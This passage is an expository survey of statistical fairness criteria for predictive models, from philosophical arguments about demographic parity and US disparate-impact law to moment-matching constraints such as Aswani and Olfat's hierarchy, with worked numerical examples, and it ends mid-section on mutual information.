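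But not every difference that develops after birth is an injustice. Some philosophers think that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the children gain an advantage and the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. Luck egalitarians, who hold that inequalities are unjust unless people are responsible for them, would disagree. John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect natural talent and motivation, provided that social class at birth does not influence them and that the institutions behind them benefit the worst off. Hertweck and colleagues therefore formulate the most plausible version of the rule to require independence if, and only if, the groups have equal innate potential and the differences between them come from mismeasurement or unjust life's bias.

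Foulds and Pan support the same idea with an image from a speech by President Lyndon Johnson. Two runners race, one with his legs in shackles. By the time the judges notice, he is forty yards behind, so removing the shackles doesn't make the race fair. The image is a good argument for compensation, but not for every form of it. A university that admits more students from a disadvantaged group can give them what they missed. But a bank that lends to people who can't repay leaves them with a default, and if injustice is why they can't repay, the loan makes their situation worse.

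Hertweck and colleagues go on to reject their own rule, with one counterexample for each direction of the "if and only if".

In the first case, a severe disorder develops before birth. Every child has the same innate risk, but pollution increases it. Discrimination has made one group, the greens, poor, and poverty forces them to live near chemical factories. The disorder is therefore more common among the greens than among the other group, the oranges, and this difference is clearly unjust. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes regular migraines for life. Doctors have a test that perfectly predicts which children need the therapy. Under the rule, they should treat the same share of each group.

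As an invented example, suppose each group has 10,000 pregnancies, and 400 green children and 100 orange children would develop the disorder. If doctors treat 250 in each group, 150 green children go without a cure and 150 orange children get migraines with no benefit. Nobody is better off than if doctors had treated the 500 who need it. The greens already suffer from the injustice, and independence would make them suffer for it again. Hertweck and colleagues stress that under the accurate test no individual has any reason to want a different decision, so this objection differs from the usual complaint about lower total welfare.

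The therapy example shows that fairness doesn't always require equal predictions, but it depends on special circumstances, and the rule keeps much of its force in competitive selection. In the example, there is enough therapy for everybody, and people who don't need it are better off without it. Jobs and university places are scarce, and most people who are turned down wanted to be accepted. Hertweck and colleagues answer that many goods are more like the therapy than they seem, since a student can suffer from a course that is too demanding. That is true of some applicants, but a rejected applicant who would have done well still has a complaint, while nobody in the medical case does.

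The other counterexample is meant to show that independence can be required even where there has been no injustice. After a flood, an algorithm sends drones to rescue people. Orange people live mostly in the crowded city and green people in the suburbs, because each group has a mild and innocent preference for neighbours of its own kind. Each drone saves more people in the city, so an algorithm that maximises lives saved will send nearly all the drones there, and an orange person might be ten times as likely to survive as a green person. Everyone needs rescue equally, and nobody deserves to drown for living in a suburb. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the groups should have equal chances, though they accept that this must be balanced against the number of lives saved.

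Giving everyone an equal chance can mean helping far fewer people. Suppose 1,000 people are stranded in a city and another 1,000 in its suburbs, and there is time for 55 rescue flights. Each flight to the city saves ten people, and each flight to the suburbs saves one. Sending every flight to the city saves 550 people. Equal chances require 5 flights to the city and 50 to the suburbs, which saves 50 people in each area, or 100 altogether. Few people would accept full independence if it meant saving 450 fewer people. The example also doesn't favour independence over separation, because if the response is whether a person needs rescue, it is positive for everyone, and equal chances among those in need are the same as equal chances overall.

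### Benefits, claims and later philosophy

Both counterexamples depend on what a decision is worth to the people it affects, which can't be learned from the history of group differences. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) extends the work of Hertweck and colleagues by arguing that the fairness of an outcome also depends on its value to the person and on that person's moral claim to it. For example, a sick patient has a strong claim to treatment, while a shopper has hardly any claim to see a particular advertisement.

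*Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) examines when maximising social welfare leads to independence, meaning equal selection rates. It uses a family of welfare rules with a parameter, alpha. When alpha is zero, the rule maximises total benefit, and larger values give more weight to people who are worse off. In one scenario, where 60% of all candidates were selected, the rule produced independence only when alpha was 0.833. With more places, the required value rose, because equal rates then meant selecting members of the protected group who would benefit little. Maximising welfare in this sense therefore leads to independence only when the weight given to the worse off matches the number of places.

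Philosophers have also asked whether any statistical criterion is necessary for fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* gives an example in which every person holds a coin and an algorithm is given each coin's exact chance of landing heads. The algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. If 60 of the 100 people in one room hold coins that favour heads, and 40 of the 100 in another room do, it predicts heads for 60% of the first room and 40% of the second. This violates independence, but the algorithm does not seem to have wronged anyone.

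The coin example is strong evidence that a fair predictor need not satisfy independence. It has little bearing on the measurement and injustice arguments, because the example is set up so that the algorithm sees the true chances and nobody's coin is the result of discrimination.

The coin example doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, since coins with the same score land heads equally often in both rooms. But Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, denies that fairness requires even calibration. He argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and that it is difficult to see why algorithms should be different. If he is right, the conflict between independence and calibration may be a practical problem for decision-makers, but it doesn't show that independence is unfair.

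*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of procedures. It holds that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across groups, and that distributive justice has separate requirements. A critic who demands equal selection rates is then objecting to how loans or jobs are distributed, and need not accuse the model of bias. This view fits the case of real but unjust differences well, but it fits the arrest example badly because the equal predictive values there would themselves depend on biased records.

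### The four-fifths rule and US law

Courts and regulators dealt with unequal selection rates long before computer scientists did. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted hiring guidelines that generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* notes that some legal frameworks also recommend measuring how well the selected people represent the population, and proves that this measure is equivalent to independence.

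Suppose an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 42 of 100 female applicants. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.70, below the threshold of 0.80, which the employer would have met by hiring 48 women. Because the rule uses a ratio, an employer that hires 10% of men and 7% of women fails, while one that hires 95% of men and 80% of women passes, even though it rejects women four times as often as men.

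The rule is only a rough guide, but Hertweck and colleagues report that vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard constraint. A low ratio does not decide a legal case by itself. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can defend an employment practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The employer's defence is close to "what you see is what you get", since it relies on evidence that the test measures something real.

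Since 1991, Title VII has also prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that adjusted test results to give two groups the same score distribution could therefore break the same statute that makes it liable for unequal selection rates.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies the ratio to hiring software but sets no minimum for it. Employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias and publish a summary of the results. If the tool makes yes-or-no selections, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. If it produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring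 group.

If groups P and Q have mean scores of 60 and 50, with standard deviations of 10 and 15, the overall median is 56. About 65.5% of P and 34.5% of Q score above it, a ratio of 0.53. But even a ratio of 1 at the median does not guarantee equal selection rates at other cut-offs. If both groups had a mean of 60 but standard deviations of 10 and 20, half of each would score above the median. An employer who interviewed only candidates scoring above 80 would still select 2.3% of the first group and 15.9% of the second.

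On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directing agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII against private employers, instructed its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that applies to recipients of federal funds.

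None of these measures changed Title VII. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into that statute in 1991, and only Congress can remove it, so workers can sue even when the federal government declines to act. State and city rules such as Local Law 144 do not depend on federal enforcement either. The four-fifths rule has less protection than the statute because it comes from agency guidelines.

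## Equal means and equal variances in place of equal distributions

Full independence requires every group to have the same pass rate at every cut-off. Few models achieve this, so researchers also study partial independence, a term for two kinds of weaker requirement.

A designer can still compare whole distributions but allow a small gap between them. Agarwal and colleagues let each group's pass rate differ from the population's by up to a chosen amount at every cut-off, and the designer can set stricter limits for some groups. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) also compares whole distributions, describing each by its quantile function, which gives the score at each rank.

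Alternatively, a designer can require exact equality for only a few features of the distributions, such as the average score, or the average and the variance. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) uses pass rates at particular cut-offs, and its condition approaches full independence as the number of cut-offs grows.

Limiting the gap in pass rates between two groups also limits the gap in their average scores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the groups' pass rates differ by at most 5 percentage points at any cut-off. Their average scores then differ by at most 5 points, because the difference in averages can't exceed the gap in pass rates added up over all cut-offs. But equal averages put no such limit on pass rates. If everyone in one group scores 55, nobody in it passes a cut-off of 75, while in another group with the same average, about 73% could score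 75 and the rest 0. A designer can also combine the two approaches, for example by letting the groups' average scores differ by up to two points.

### Mean parity and mean-and-variance parity

Mean parity requires the average prediction to be the same in every group:

E[f(X) | A = a] = E[f(X) | A = b] for all groups a and b.

Mean-and-variance parity adds the condition

Var(f(X) | A = a) = Var(f(X) | A = b) for all groups a and b.

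The mean and the variance depend on the first two moments of a distribution, the averages of f and f². Equating both moments across groups is therefore the same as equating means and variances.

For yes-or-no decisions, mean parity gives full independence. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, a group's average decision is its selection rate. A lender who approves 45 of 100 applicants has an average decision of 0.45. That average determines the whole distribution, including the variance, 0.45 × 0.55. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, also treat averages as rates when they discuss errors. Among people with a negative response, the average of a 0-or-1 score is the false positive rate.

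Equal means and equal variances therefore differ from independence only when the output is a score. A lender can equalise the average score of two groups and still approve them at very different rates, so it matters which quantity the designer averages.

### Correlation and mean parity

When A has two values, mean parity is equivalent to zero correlation between the score and A. Suppose A equals 1 for a share p of people and 0 for the rest, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average scores of the two groups. The covariance of f and A is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product fA equals f for people with A = 1 and zero for everyone else, so its average is pμ₁. The average of A is p, and the average of f is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀. Hence

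Cov(f, A) = pμ₁ − p[pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Both groups have members, so p(1 − p) is positive and the covariance is zero exactly when μ₁ = μ₀. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it is zero in the same cases, as long as the scores vary.

A fixed, nonzero limit on covariance protects small groups less, because the covariance equals the gap between the group averages multiplied by p(1 − p). If the groups are the same size, this factor is 0.25, and a covariance of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of 2 points. If one group makes up 5% of the population, the factor is 0.0475, and the same covariance corresponds to a gap of 10.5 points.

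With three or more groups, the analyst has to check the correlation between the score and membership in each group separately. A single correlation between score and group number can miss differences in average scores. For example, if three equally large groups numbered 1, 2 and 3 have average scores of 50, 60 and 50, that correlation is zero, although group 2 averages ten points more than the others.

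The equivalence also breaks down when A is continuous. Take an insurer whose customers are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, and rescale age so that A runs from −1 to 1, with 0 at age 50. Suppose the insurer's risk score is f = A², which is highest for the youngest and the oldest customers. Then

Cov(f, A) = E[A³] − E[A²] E[A] = 0 − (1/3) × 0 = 0.

Positive and negative values of A³ cancel out, so age and score are uncorrelated even though age completely determines the score. The average score is 1 at ages 20 and 80 but 0 at age 50, which is the largest violation of mean parity possible for a score between 0 and 1. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If the insurer refuses everyone under 35 or over 65, its decisions are also uncorrelated with age.

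Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, use a measure that avoids this failure. Their DPVar is the variance, across the population, of the average score at each value of A:

DPVar = Var(E[f(X) | A]).

The variance of the score's conditional mean given A is zero exactly when mean parity holds, whatever kind of attribute A is. For two groups, it equals p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)². For the insurer, it is 4/45, which is the entire variance of the score.

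They also built an artificial data set in which one feature's average follows a wavy curve in part of the sensitive attribute, and they adjusted the curve until its linear correlation with the attribute was zero. Two penalties on linear association missed the resulting difference in means. A method that estimated the average score at each value of A came close to the best possible trade-off between accuracy and DPVar over almost the whole range.

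Zero correlation guarantees full independence if the score and a continuous attribute are jointly normal. In that case, the score's average changes linearly with the attribute, if at all, and its variance stays the same. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, interpret the early correlation measures from research on testing and hiring as relaxations of independence, separation and sufficiency under this assumption. The assumption can't hold for an attribute with two values, such as membership of group P or Q.

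### What equal means do to pass rates

Two equally large groups, P and Q, have normally distributed scores. P has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and Q has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. A designer could reach mean parity by subtracting 5 from every score in P and adding 5 to every score in Q, so that both groups average 55.

Before the change, 6.7% of P and 4.8% of Q passed the cut-off of 75. The cut-off is now two standard deviations above the mean in P, (75 − 55)/10, and 1.33 in Q, (75 − 55)/15, so 2.3% of P and 9.1% of Q pass. The gap has grown from 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points and now favours Q.

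Before the change, P's higher mean partly offset Q's greater spread at high cut-offs. Equalising the means removed that offset. Q now has more of the very high scores and more of the very low ones. An employer that used the scores only to reject people below 35 would reject 9.1% of Q and 2.3% of P.

The designer can then equalise the spread by stretching P's scores away from 55 and squeezing Q's towards it until both standard deviations are 12.5. Since a mean and a variance determine a normal distribution, the two groups now have identical distributions. At a cut-off of 75, 5.5% of each group passes.

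| Cut-off | Original scores: P, Q | Equal means: P, Q | Equal means and variances: both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 81.6%, 47.3% | 65.5%, 60.5% | 62.6% |
| 60 | 50.0%, 25.2% | 30.9%, 36.9% | 34.5% |
| 75 | 6.7%, 4.8% | 2.3%, 9.1% | 5.5% |
| 80 | 2.3%, 2.3% | 0.6%, 4.8% | 2.3% |
| 90 | 0.13%, 0.38% | 0.02%, 0.98% | 0.26% |

Mean parity still reduced the gap in pass rates at a cut-off of 51 from 34 points to 5, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the groups from 0.34 to 0.10. But at a cut-off of 80, where the pass rates had been equal, members of Q became nearly eight times as likely to pass. Whether the change was an improvement depends on the decision-maker's cut-off.

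Scores can have this problem and still satisfy independence within a tolerance. In the equal-means example, each group's pass rate is within 4.8 percentage points of the population's at every cut-off, so the scores satisfy Agarwal and colleagues' condition with a tolerance of 0.05. Yet members of Q are four times as likely as members of P to score above 75.

Scores often vary more in one group than in another because a model with little information about a group's members gives most of them scores close to the group's average, while a model with good information spreads its scores out. Suppose a lender has long records on one group and short ones on another, and shifts the scores until the averages match. Few applicants from the group with short records will then get the highest scores, and many who would certainly repay will not.

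Earlier recommendation algorithms by Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues matched only the groups' average predictions, which left information about the sensitive attribute in the variance and higher moments. In *Recommendation Independence* (2018), they developed new versions that also deal with the variance, and found that these removed more of the information.

Steinberg and colleagues simulated predictions for 1,000 people in two groups and estimated the mutual information between score and group, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (the score fully determines the group). The estimate was 0.27 when the groups' scores differed in mean and 0.08 when they differed in variance. The difference in variance gave less information about group membership in this simulation, but a criterion that compares only means would not detect it.

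### Scores that are not normal

Real scores are rarely normal, so groups with the same mean and variance can still have very different distributions. For example, the lender's district model gives a score of 0.7 to the North and 0.2 to the South. The average score is 0.6 in Group 1 and 0.3 in Group 2, and the standard deviation is 0.2 in both.

Suppose the lender subtracts 0.15 from every score in Group 1 and adds 0.15 to every score in Group 2. Both groups then have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which satisfies mean-and-variance parity exactly. In Group 1, 80% of applicants now have a score of 0.55 and the rest have 0.05. In Group 2, 20% have a score of 0.85 and the rest have 0.35. The cut-off is still 0.5, so the lender approves 80% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2, as it did before the adjustment.

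The difference can also be large when one group's scores are normal. A standard normal distribution and a fair coin that scores 1 for heads and −1 for tails both have mean 0 and variance 1. At a cut-off of 1.5, 6.7% of the normal scores pass and none of the coin's do. At a cut-off of 1, half of the coin's scores pass, compared with 15.9% of the normal scores. That gap of 34 percentage points is about as large as the greatest gap between P and Q before any adjustment.

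*On an extreme two-point distribution* (Chebotarev, Kondrik and Mikhaylov, 2007) shows that the share of people who pass a cut-off under a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 never differs from the share under the standard normal by more than 54.1 percentage points. In the worst case, about 96% of people score 0.21 and the remaining 4% score −4.7. At a cut-off of 0.21, about 96% pass, compared with 42% under the normal distribution.

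If neither group's scores are normally distributed, pass rates at a cut-off near the mean can differ by almost 100 percentage points. Suppose 99% of the first group score 0.1 and 1% score −10, while the second group has the same scores with the signs reversed. Both groups have a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1, but at a cut-off of 0, 99% of the first group and 1% of the second pass.

### A limit at high cut-offs

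Far from the mean, equal means and variances do limit the gap. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Pr(f ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²) for every k > 0.

To prove it, write Z for the standardised score (f − μ)/σ, which has mean 0 and variance 1. For any positive u, a person with Z ≥ k also has (Z + u)² ≥ (k + u)². The share of such people can't exceed the average of (Z + u)² divided by (k + u)². The average of (Z + u)² is 1 + u², so

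Pr(Z ≥ k) ≤ (1 + u²)/(k + u)².

Setting u = 1/k makes the right side as small as possible, and it simplifies to 1/(1 + k²).

If two groups have the same mean and variance, a cut-off k standard deviations above one group's mean is also k standard deviations above the other's. By Cantelli's inequality, both pass rates then lie between 0 and 1/(1 + k²), so the gap between them is at most 1/(1 + k²). The same limit applies to a cut-off k standard deviations below the mean, because the inequality also bounds the share of each group that fails.

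| Standard deviations above the mean | Largest possible gap (percentage points) | Pass rate if both groups are normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 30.9% |
| 1 | 50 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.13% |
| 5 | 3.8 | Below 0.0001% |

This limit can't be improved without further assumptions. Pinelis (2010), in *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli*, gives a two-point distribution for which Cantelli's inequality is an equality. For k = 2, 20% of one group score 2 and 80% score −0.5. If the other group's scores follow the fair coin, nobody in it reaches 2, so the gap is exactly 20 percentage points. The inequality is named after Francesco Cantelli but apparently goes back to work Chebyshev published in 1874, according to a footnote in *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023).

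The guarantee is weak for selective decisions. Suppose both groups have a mean score of 55 and a standard deviation of 12.5, and an employer interviews only people who score at least 80. The groups' interview rates can differ by at most 20 percentage points, but the employer could still interview 20% of one group and nobody from the other. Because the bound limits the difference between the rates but not their ratio, an employer can't use it to check compliance with the four-fifths rule.

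Equal means and variances together still guarantee much more than equal means alone. For scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 55 in both groups, the gap at a cut-off of 75 can reach 73 percentage points. If both groups also have a standard deviation of 12.5, the cut-off is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean and the gap can't exceed 28 points.

*Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)* (Lindsay and Basak, 2000) explains that sharing a given set of moments constrains two distributions very little near their centers but much more in their tails. Cook gives the formula for the paper's bound in a blog post, and for a shared mean and variance it is the same 1/(1 + k²). Matching higher moments as well tightens the bound in the tails.

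### Why use the weaker versions

Sometimes people care mainly about the average. In an example from Petrulionyte and colleagues, a job advertising platform may want to recommend jobs with the same average salary to different demographic groups, while allowing for differences in how many people want remote work or flexible hours. Full independence would require the same share of each group to see jobs at every salary level. Mean parity suits this case fairly well because nobody applies a cut-off to the recommended salary. An employer that knows it will always use a cut-off of 75 would do better to equalize pass rates at that cut-off and ignore the average.

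Requiring less than full independence can also preserve accuracy. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* states that full independence often causes a severe loss of accuracy in regression, partly because it changes predictions in ranges where nobody had a fairness concern. Petrulionyte and colleagues' artificial data set shows how large the difference in accuracy can be. Besides the feature with the hidden difference in means, it has a second feature whose average is the same at every value of A but whose spread varies. By their formulas, the best linear model has an average squared error of 0.03 with no fairness requirement and 1.01 under mean parity, which forces it to drop the first feature. Full independence would force a linear model to drop the second feature too and give everyone the same prediction, for an error of 6.01. They chose the data to bring out this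 contrast, and a nonlinear model could recover part of the loss.

The weaker criteria also involve far fewer conditions. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) points out that every continuous score yields infinitely many yes-or-no classifiers, one for each cut-off. Full independence imposes a condition on each of them, and Agarwal and colleagues call this the main obstacle to training a model under the criterion. Mean parity requires only one equation for two groups and nine for ten groups, and mean-and-variance parity requires twice as many.

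A few averages are easier to estimate than a whole distribution. If scores in group P have a standard deviation of 10, the average score of 100 people from the group has a standard error of 1 point. If 5% of a group passes a high cut-off, a sample of 100 contains about five people who pass, and the estimated pass rate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, nearly half the rate. Estimating the full distribution requires many such rates. Steinberg and colleagues note that an analyst must either assume a shape for the distribution or estimate its density numerically.

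This advantage shrinks when the attribute is continuous and has many dimensions, because hardly any two people share the same value of A, so there are no groups to average over. Petrulionyte and colleagues calculated that one earlier estimator of mean parity, with a grid of 18 values for each attribute, would need about 3.6 trillion grid points to handle ten demographic percentages.

Finally, some of these conditions are easy to impose during training. In a linear model, the difference between two groups' average predictions is a weighted sum of the differences between their average features, with the model's coefficients as the weights. Mean parity is therefore one linear equation in the coefficients, which standard methods for linear regression can handle exactly. Variance depends on products of coefficients, so equal variances give a quadratic equation, and finding the most accurate model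 that satisfies it can be much harder. But the difficulty depends on the model, and Kamishima and colleagues added variance matching to their recommendation algorithms without increasing the computational complexity.

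## Adding moments until independence is reached

Groups with equal means and variances can still have very different pass rates, because their score distributions can differ in skewness and other features that depend on higher moments. For most scores, matching every moment removes all these differences. This follows from a theorem Mark Kac published in 1936, which Aswani and Olfat extended from single variables to vectors.

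### Kac's theorem

The score f and the attribute A are independent exactly when every mixed moment factorises:

E[A^m f^q] = E[A^m] × E[f^q] for all whole numbers m, q ≥ 1.

Independent variables clearly satisfy this. To prove the converse, Aswani and Olfat expand the exponentials in the average of e^(sf + tA) as power series:

E[e^(sf + tA)] = Σ s^q t^m E[A^m f^q] / (q! m!), summed over all m, q ≥ 0.

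If every mixed moment factorises, E[e^(sf + tA)] equals E[e^(sf)] × E[e^(tA)]. The two are equal for all small s and t only if f and A are independent.

The theorem requires the average of e^(sf + tA) to be finite when s and t are close to zero, which means that extreme values must become rare at least exponentially fast. Normal variables and scores with a fixed minimum and maximum satisfy this condition, but the cube of a normal variable does not. If one group's scores follow that distribution, another group's scores can follow a different distribution with the same moments, so even equating all the moments would not guarantee independence.

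The theorem becomes simpler when A has two values. If A is 0 or 1, then A^m equals A, so the conditions with m ≥ 2 repeat those with m = 1. The remaining conditions are

E[f^q | A = 1] = E[f^q | A = 0] for q = 1, 2, 3, and so on.

The averages of the score f, of f², of f³ and of every higher power must be the same in both groups. In the district example, the lender's shifted scores have the same mean and variance in both groups, but the average of f³ is 0.133 in Group 1 and 0.157 in Group 2.

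Those scores take only four values, so equating three moments would have been enough for full independence. In general, a score with k possible values needs k − 1 moments, so a yes-or-no decision needs only the mean.

If a score has a continuous range of values, independence may require all of its moments to match across groups, and the gap in pass rates can shrink slowly as more moments match. For example, one group's scores might follow the standard normal distribution, while the other group's take only a few values, chosen to match as many of the normal moments as possible.

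| Values in the second group | Moments that match | Largest gap in pass rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 34 |
| 3 | 5 | 33 |
| 5 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 19 | 19 |

Real groups rarely differ in this way, because a model usually scores both groups with the same formula. But the table shows that matching moments is an inefficient way to control pass rates when nothing else is known about the distributions.

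### A hierarchy of constraints

Aswani and Olfat turned the theorem into a series of training problems. At level (g, h), the designer looks for the model with the lowest training error that satisfies

| Eₙ[A^m f^q] − Eₙ[A^m] × Eₙ[f^q] | ≤ Δ(m, q) for m = 1, …, g and q = 1, …, h.

Eₙ is the average over a sample of n people, and Δ(m, q) is the tolerance for each condition. Raising g adds powers of the attribute, and raising h adds powers of the score. With tolerances of zero and data on the whole population, the levels correspond to these criteria:

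| Level | A has two values | A is continuous and bounded |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Mean parity | f is uncorrelated with A |
| (1, 2) | Mean-and-variance parity | f and f² are uncorrelated with A |
| (g, 1) for every g | Mean parity | Mean parity |
| (g, 2) for every g | Mean-and-variance parity | Mean-and-variance parity |
| (g, h) for every g and h | Independence | Independence |

The insurer whose risk score is the square of rescaled age shows why a continuous attribute needs higher values of g. Every power of that score is uncorrelated with age, so the score satisfies level (1, h) for every h. But it fails level (2, 1), because E[A²f] − E[A²]E[f] = 1/5 − 1/9, or about 0.09.

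The theory covers scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, which may include powers and products of the original data. The conditions are then polynomials in the weights, and those with q = 1 are linear. Each condition with q = 2 involves the difference between two convex quadratic functions, such as the average squared scores of two groups. A standard method replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the current solution, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. It finds a solution that small adjustments can't improve, though a better one may exist. For higher powers, a designer can in principle approximate the best solution by solving convex problems, but these are often very large.

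### Why the tolerances must shrink but stay above zero

Even when a model satisfies independence in the population, its sample moments will almost never match exactly across groups. Aswani and Olfat illustrate this with a single yes-or-no feature that is independent of group. If half of each group has the feature and the score is b times the feature, every value of b satisfies independence. But if the designer samples 500 people from each group, the numbers with the feature are equal only about 2.5% of the time. In any other sample, a tolerance of zero forces b to be zero, so everyone gets the same score. Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because the chance of an exact tie falls to about 0.25% with 50,000 people from each group.

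A fixed positive tolerance avoids this problem but permits some dependence however large the sample becomes. The tolerance must therefore approach zero, but more slowly than the sampling error. Aswani and Olfat set it to 3(1 + log n) times a bound on the sampling error that falls in proportion to 1/√n. When the sample grows from 1,000 people to a million, the error bound shrinks by a factor of 32 and the tolerance by a factor of 17. The set of permitted models converges to the set of models that satisfy independence if the variables are bounded and g and h also grow in proportion to log n, slowly enough for the tolerances to approach zero.

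These formulas are of little use for choosing a tolerance in practice. Take a model with ten features between −1 and 1, an attribute in the same range, and weights whose squares add up to at most 1. For a sample of 1,000 people, the formula gives a tolerance of about 76 for the covariance, even though the covariance can't exceed 3.2. The guarantee for finite samples also sets how fast the levels should rise, and at that rate this model would need a sample of more than 70 billion people to reach level (2, 2).

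For practical work, Aswani and Olfat suggest Δ(m, q) = ε^(m+q) × m! × q!, which leaves only ε to choose. If ε is 0.1, the tolerance is 0.01 for the covariance of f and A, and 0.002 for the covariance of f² and A. They test different values of ε on held-out data, but this can show only the best accuracy available at each degree of dependence, so the designer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

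### How much dependence can remain

Training can equate only finitely many moments. Aswani and Olfat measure the remaining dependence by comparing characteristic functions, which are the averages of cos(tf) and sin(tf) at each frequency t. Two distributions are identical exactly when these averages agree at every frequency. Low frequencies reflect a distribution's broad shape, and high frequencies its fine detail.

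With two groups and scores between −1 and 1, suppose the first h moments match. Expanding the cosine and sine as power series shows that the groups' characteristic functions differ by at most

2|t|^(h+1) / (h+1)!

at frequency t. When four moments match, the difference at t = 1 is at most 0.017, but at t = 3 the limit is 4, which is useless because the difference can never exceed 2. When ten moments match, the limit at t = 3 is 0.009. Each extra moment therefore extends the range of frequencies over which the groups must nearly agree.

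Aswani and Olfat's general bound has (g+1)! × (h+1)! in the denominator. For bounded variables, it implies that the remaining dependence falls roughly in proportion to 1/g when g and h rise together. As printed, the bound would also fall to zero if only g rose. That can't be right for two groups, where raising g adds no new conditions, because it would imply that mean parity guarantees independence.

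### Experiments

Aswani and Olfat gave detailed results in an early version of their paper. They trained support vector machines, linear classifiers whose training penalises errors and points too close to the boundary, and required the moments with q = 1 to match exactly in the training data. At level (1, 2), they also penalised differences in the second moment. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a person with a positive response scores higher than a person with a negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

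| Data set | AUC: no requirement, level (1, 1), level (1, 2) | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance: no requirement, level (1, 1), level (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.894, 0.875, 0.628 | 0.333, 0.232, 0.106 |
| Reoffending | 0.727, 0.559, 0.577 | 0.286, 0.060, 0.049 |
| Wine quality | 0.798, 0.788, 0.778 | 0.273, 0.103, 0.069 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.643, 0.642, 0.617 | 0.157, 0.157, 0.079 |
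| Statlog | 0.998, 0.992, 0.937 | 0.331, 0.331, 0.216 |

On the Parkinson's and Statlog data, equating the means did not reduce the distance between the groups. Adding the second moment halved the distance on the Parkinson's data and reduced it by a third on the Statlog data. On the reoffending data, equating the means removed most of the distance but also most of the model's predictive value. On the income data, adding the second moment reduced predictive value more than equating the means did.

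The loss of accuracy varied just as much for numerical predictions. At level (1, 2), the distance on the wine data fell from 0.285 to 0.065, while the squared error rose only from 0.712 to 0.737. On data about crime in US communities, the distance fell from 0.414 to 0.049, but the squared error rose from 0.355 to 0.897.

Aswani and Olfat found that level (3, 1) added little and concluded that low levels are largely sufficient. But level (3, 1) adds powers of the attribute, which changes nothing when there are two groups. They never tested the third moment of the score, so we can't tell from their experiments whether it matters.

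The final version of the paper covers 16 data sets of 453 to 29,623 records each and goes up to level (2, 2). On three of them, some constrained models were both more accurate and closer to independence than the unconstrained one. Loose moment constraints can do this by preventing a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. The distances look smaller in this version because Aswani and Olfat compared the joint distribution of score and attribute with what it would be if the two were independent. For two groups, this distance is the usual one multiplied by p(1 − p), so it can't exceed 0.25.

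### Morphine doses

Aswani and Olfat also applied the hierarchy to morphine dosing, using 7,156 prescriptions for 4,612 patients in a public database of intensive-care records. The sensitive attribute was whether a patient had private or government insurance. They chose it over sex and ethnicity because those two can be medically relevant to the dose. In the recorded prescriptions, insurance type was strongly associated with the dose even after adjustment for the other variables.

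The model predicted a dose from a patient's age, weight, vital signs and other details, but not insurance type. Its training error weighted each unit of under-prescription twice as heavily as a unit of over-prescription. At level (1, 1), one choice of tolerance reduced the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by 45% and raised the error by 0.5%. The strictest model at level (1, 2) reduced the distance by 70% and raised the error by 1.5%.

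That is a large reduction for a small increase in error, but the error is measured against the doses doctors prescribed, which may not be what the patients needed. Aswani and Olfat cite reports that low-income patients' pain is more likely to go undiagnosed. If doctors gave some of these patients too little morphine, a model that corrected the mistake could have a higher measured error.

### Measures that are zero only under independence

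Instead of checking moments one at a time, a designer can use a single measure that is zero only under full independence. Several such measures exist, and designers also use them as penalties when training models.

Mutual information compares the joint distribution of score and attribute with the product of their separate distributions:

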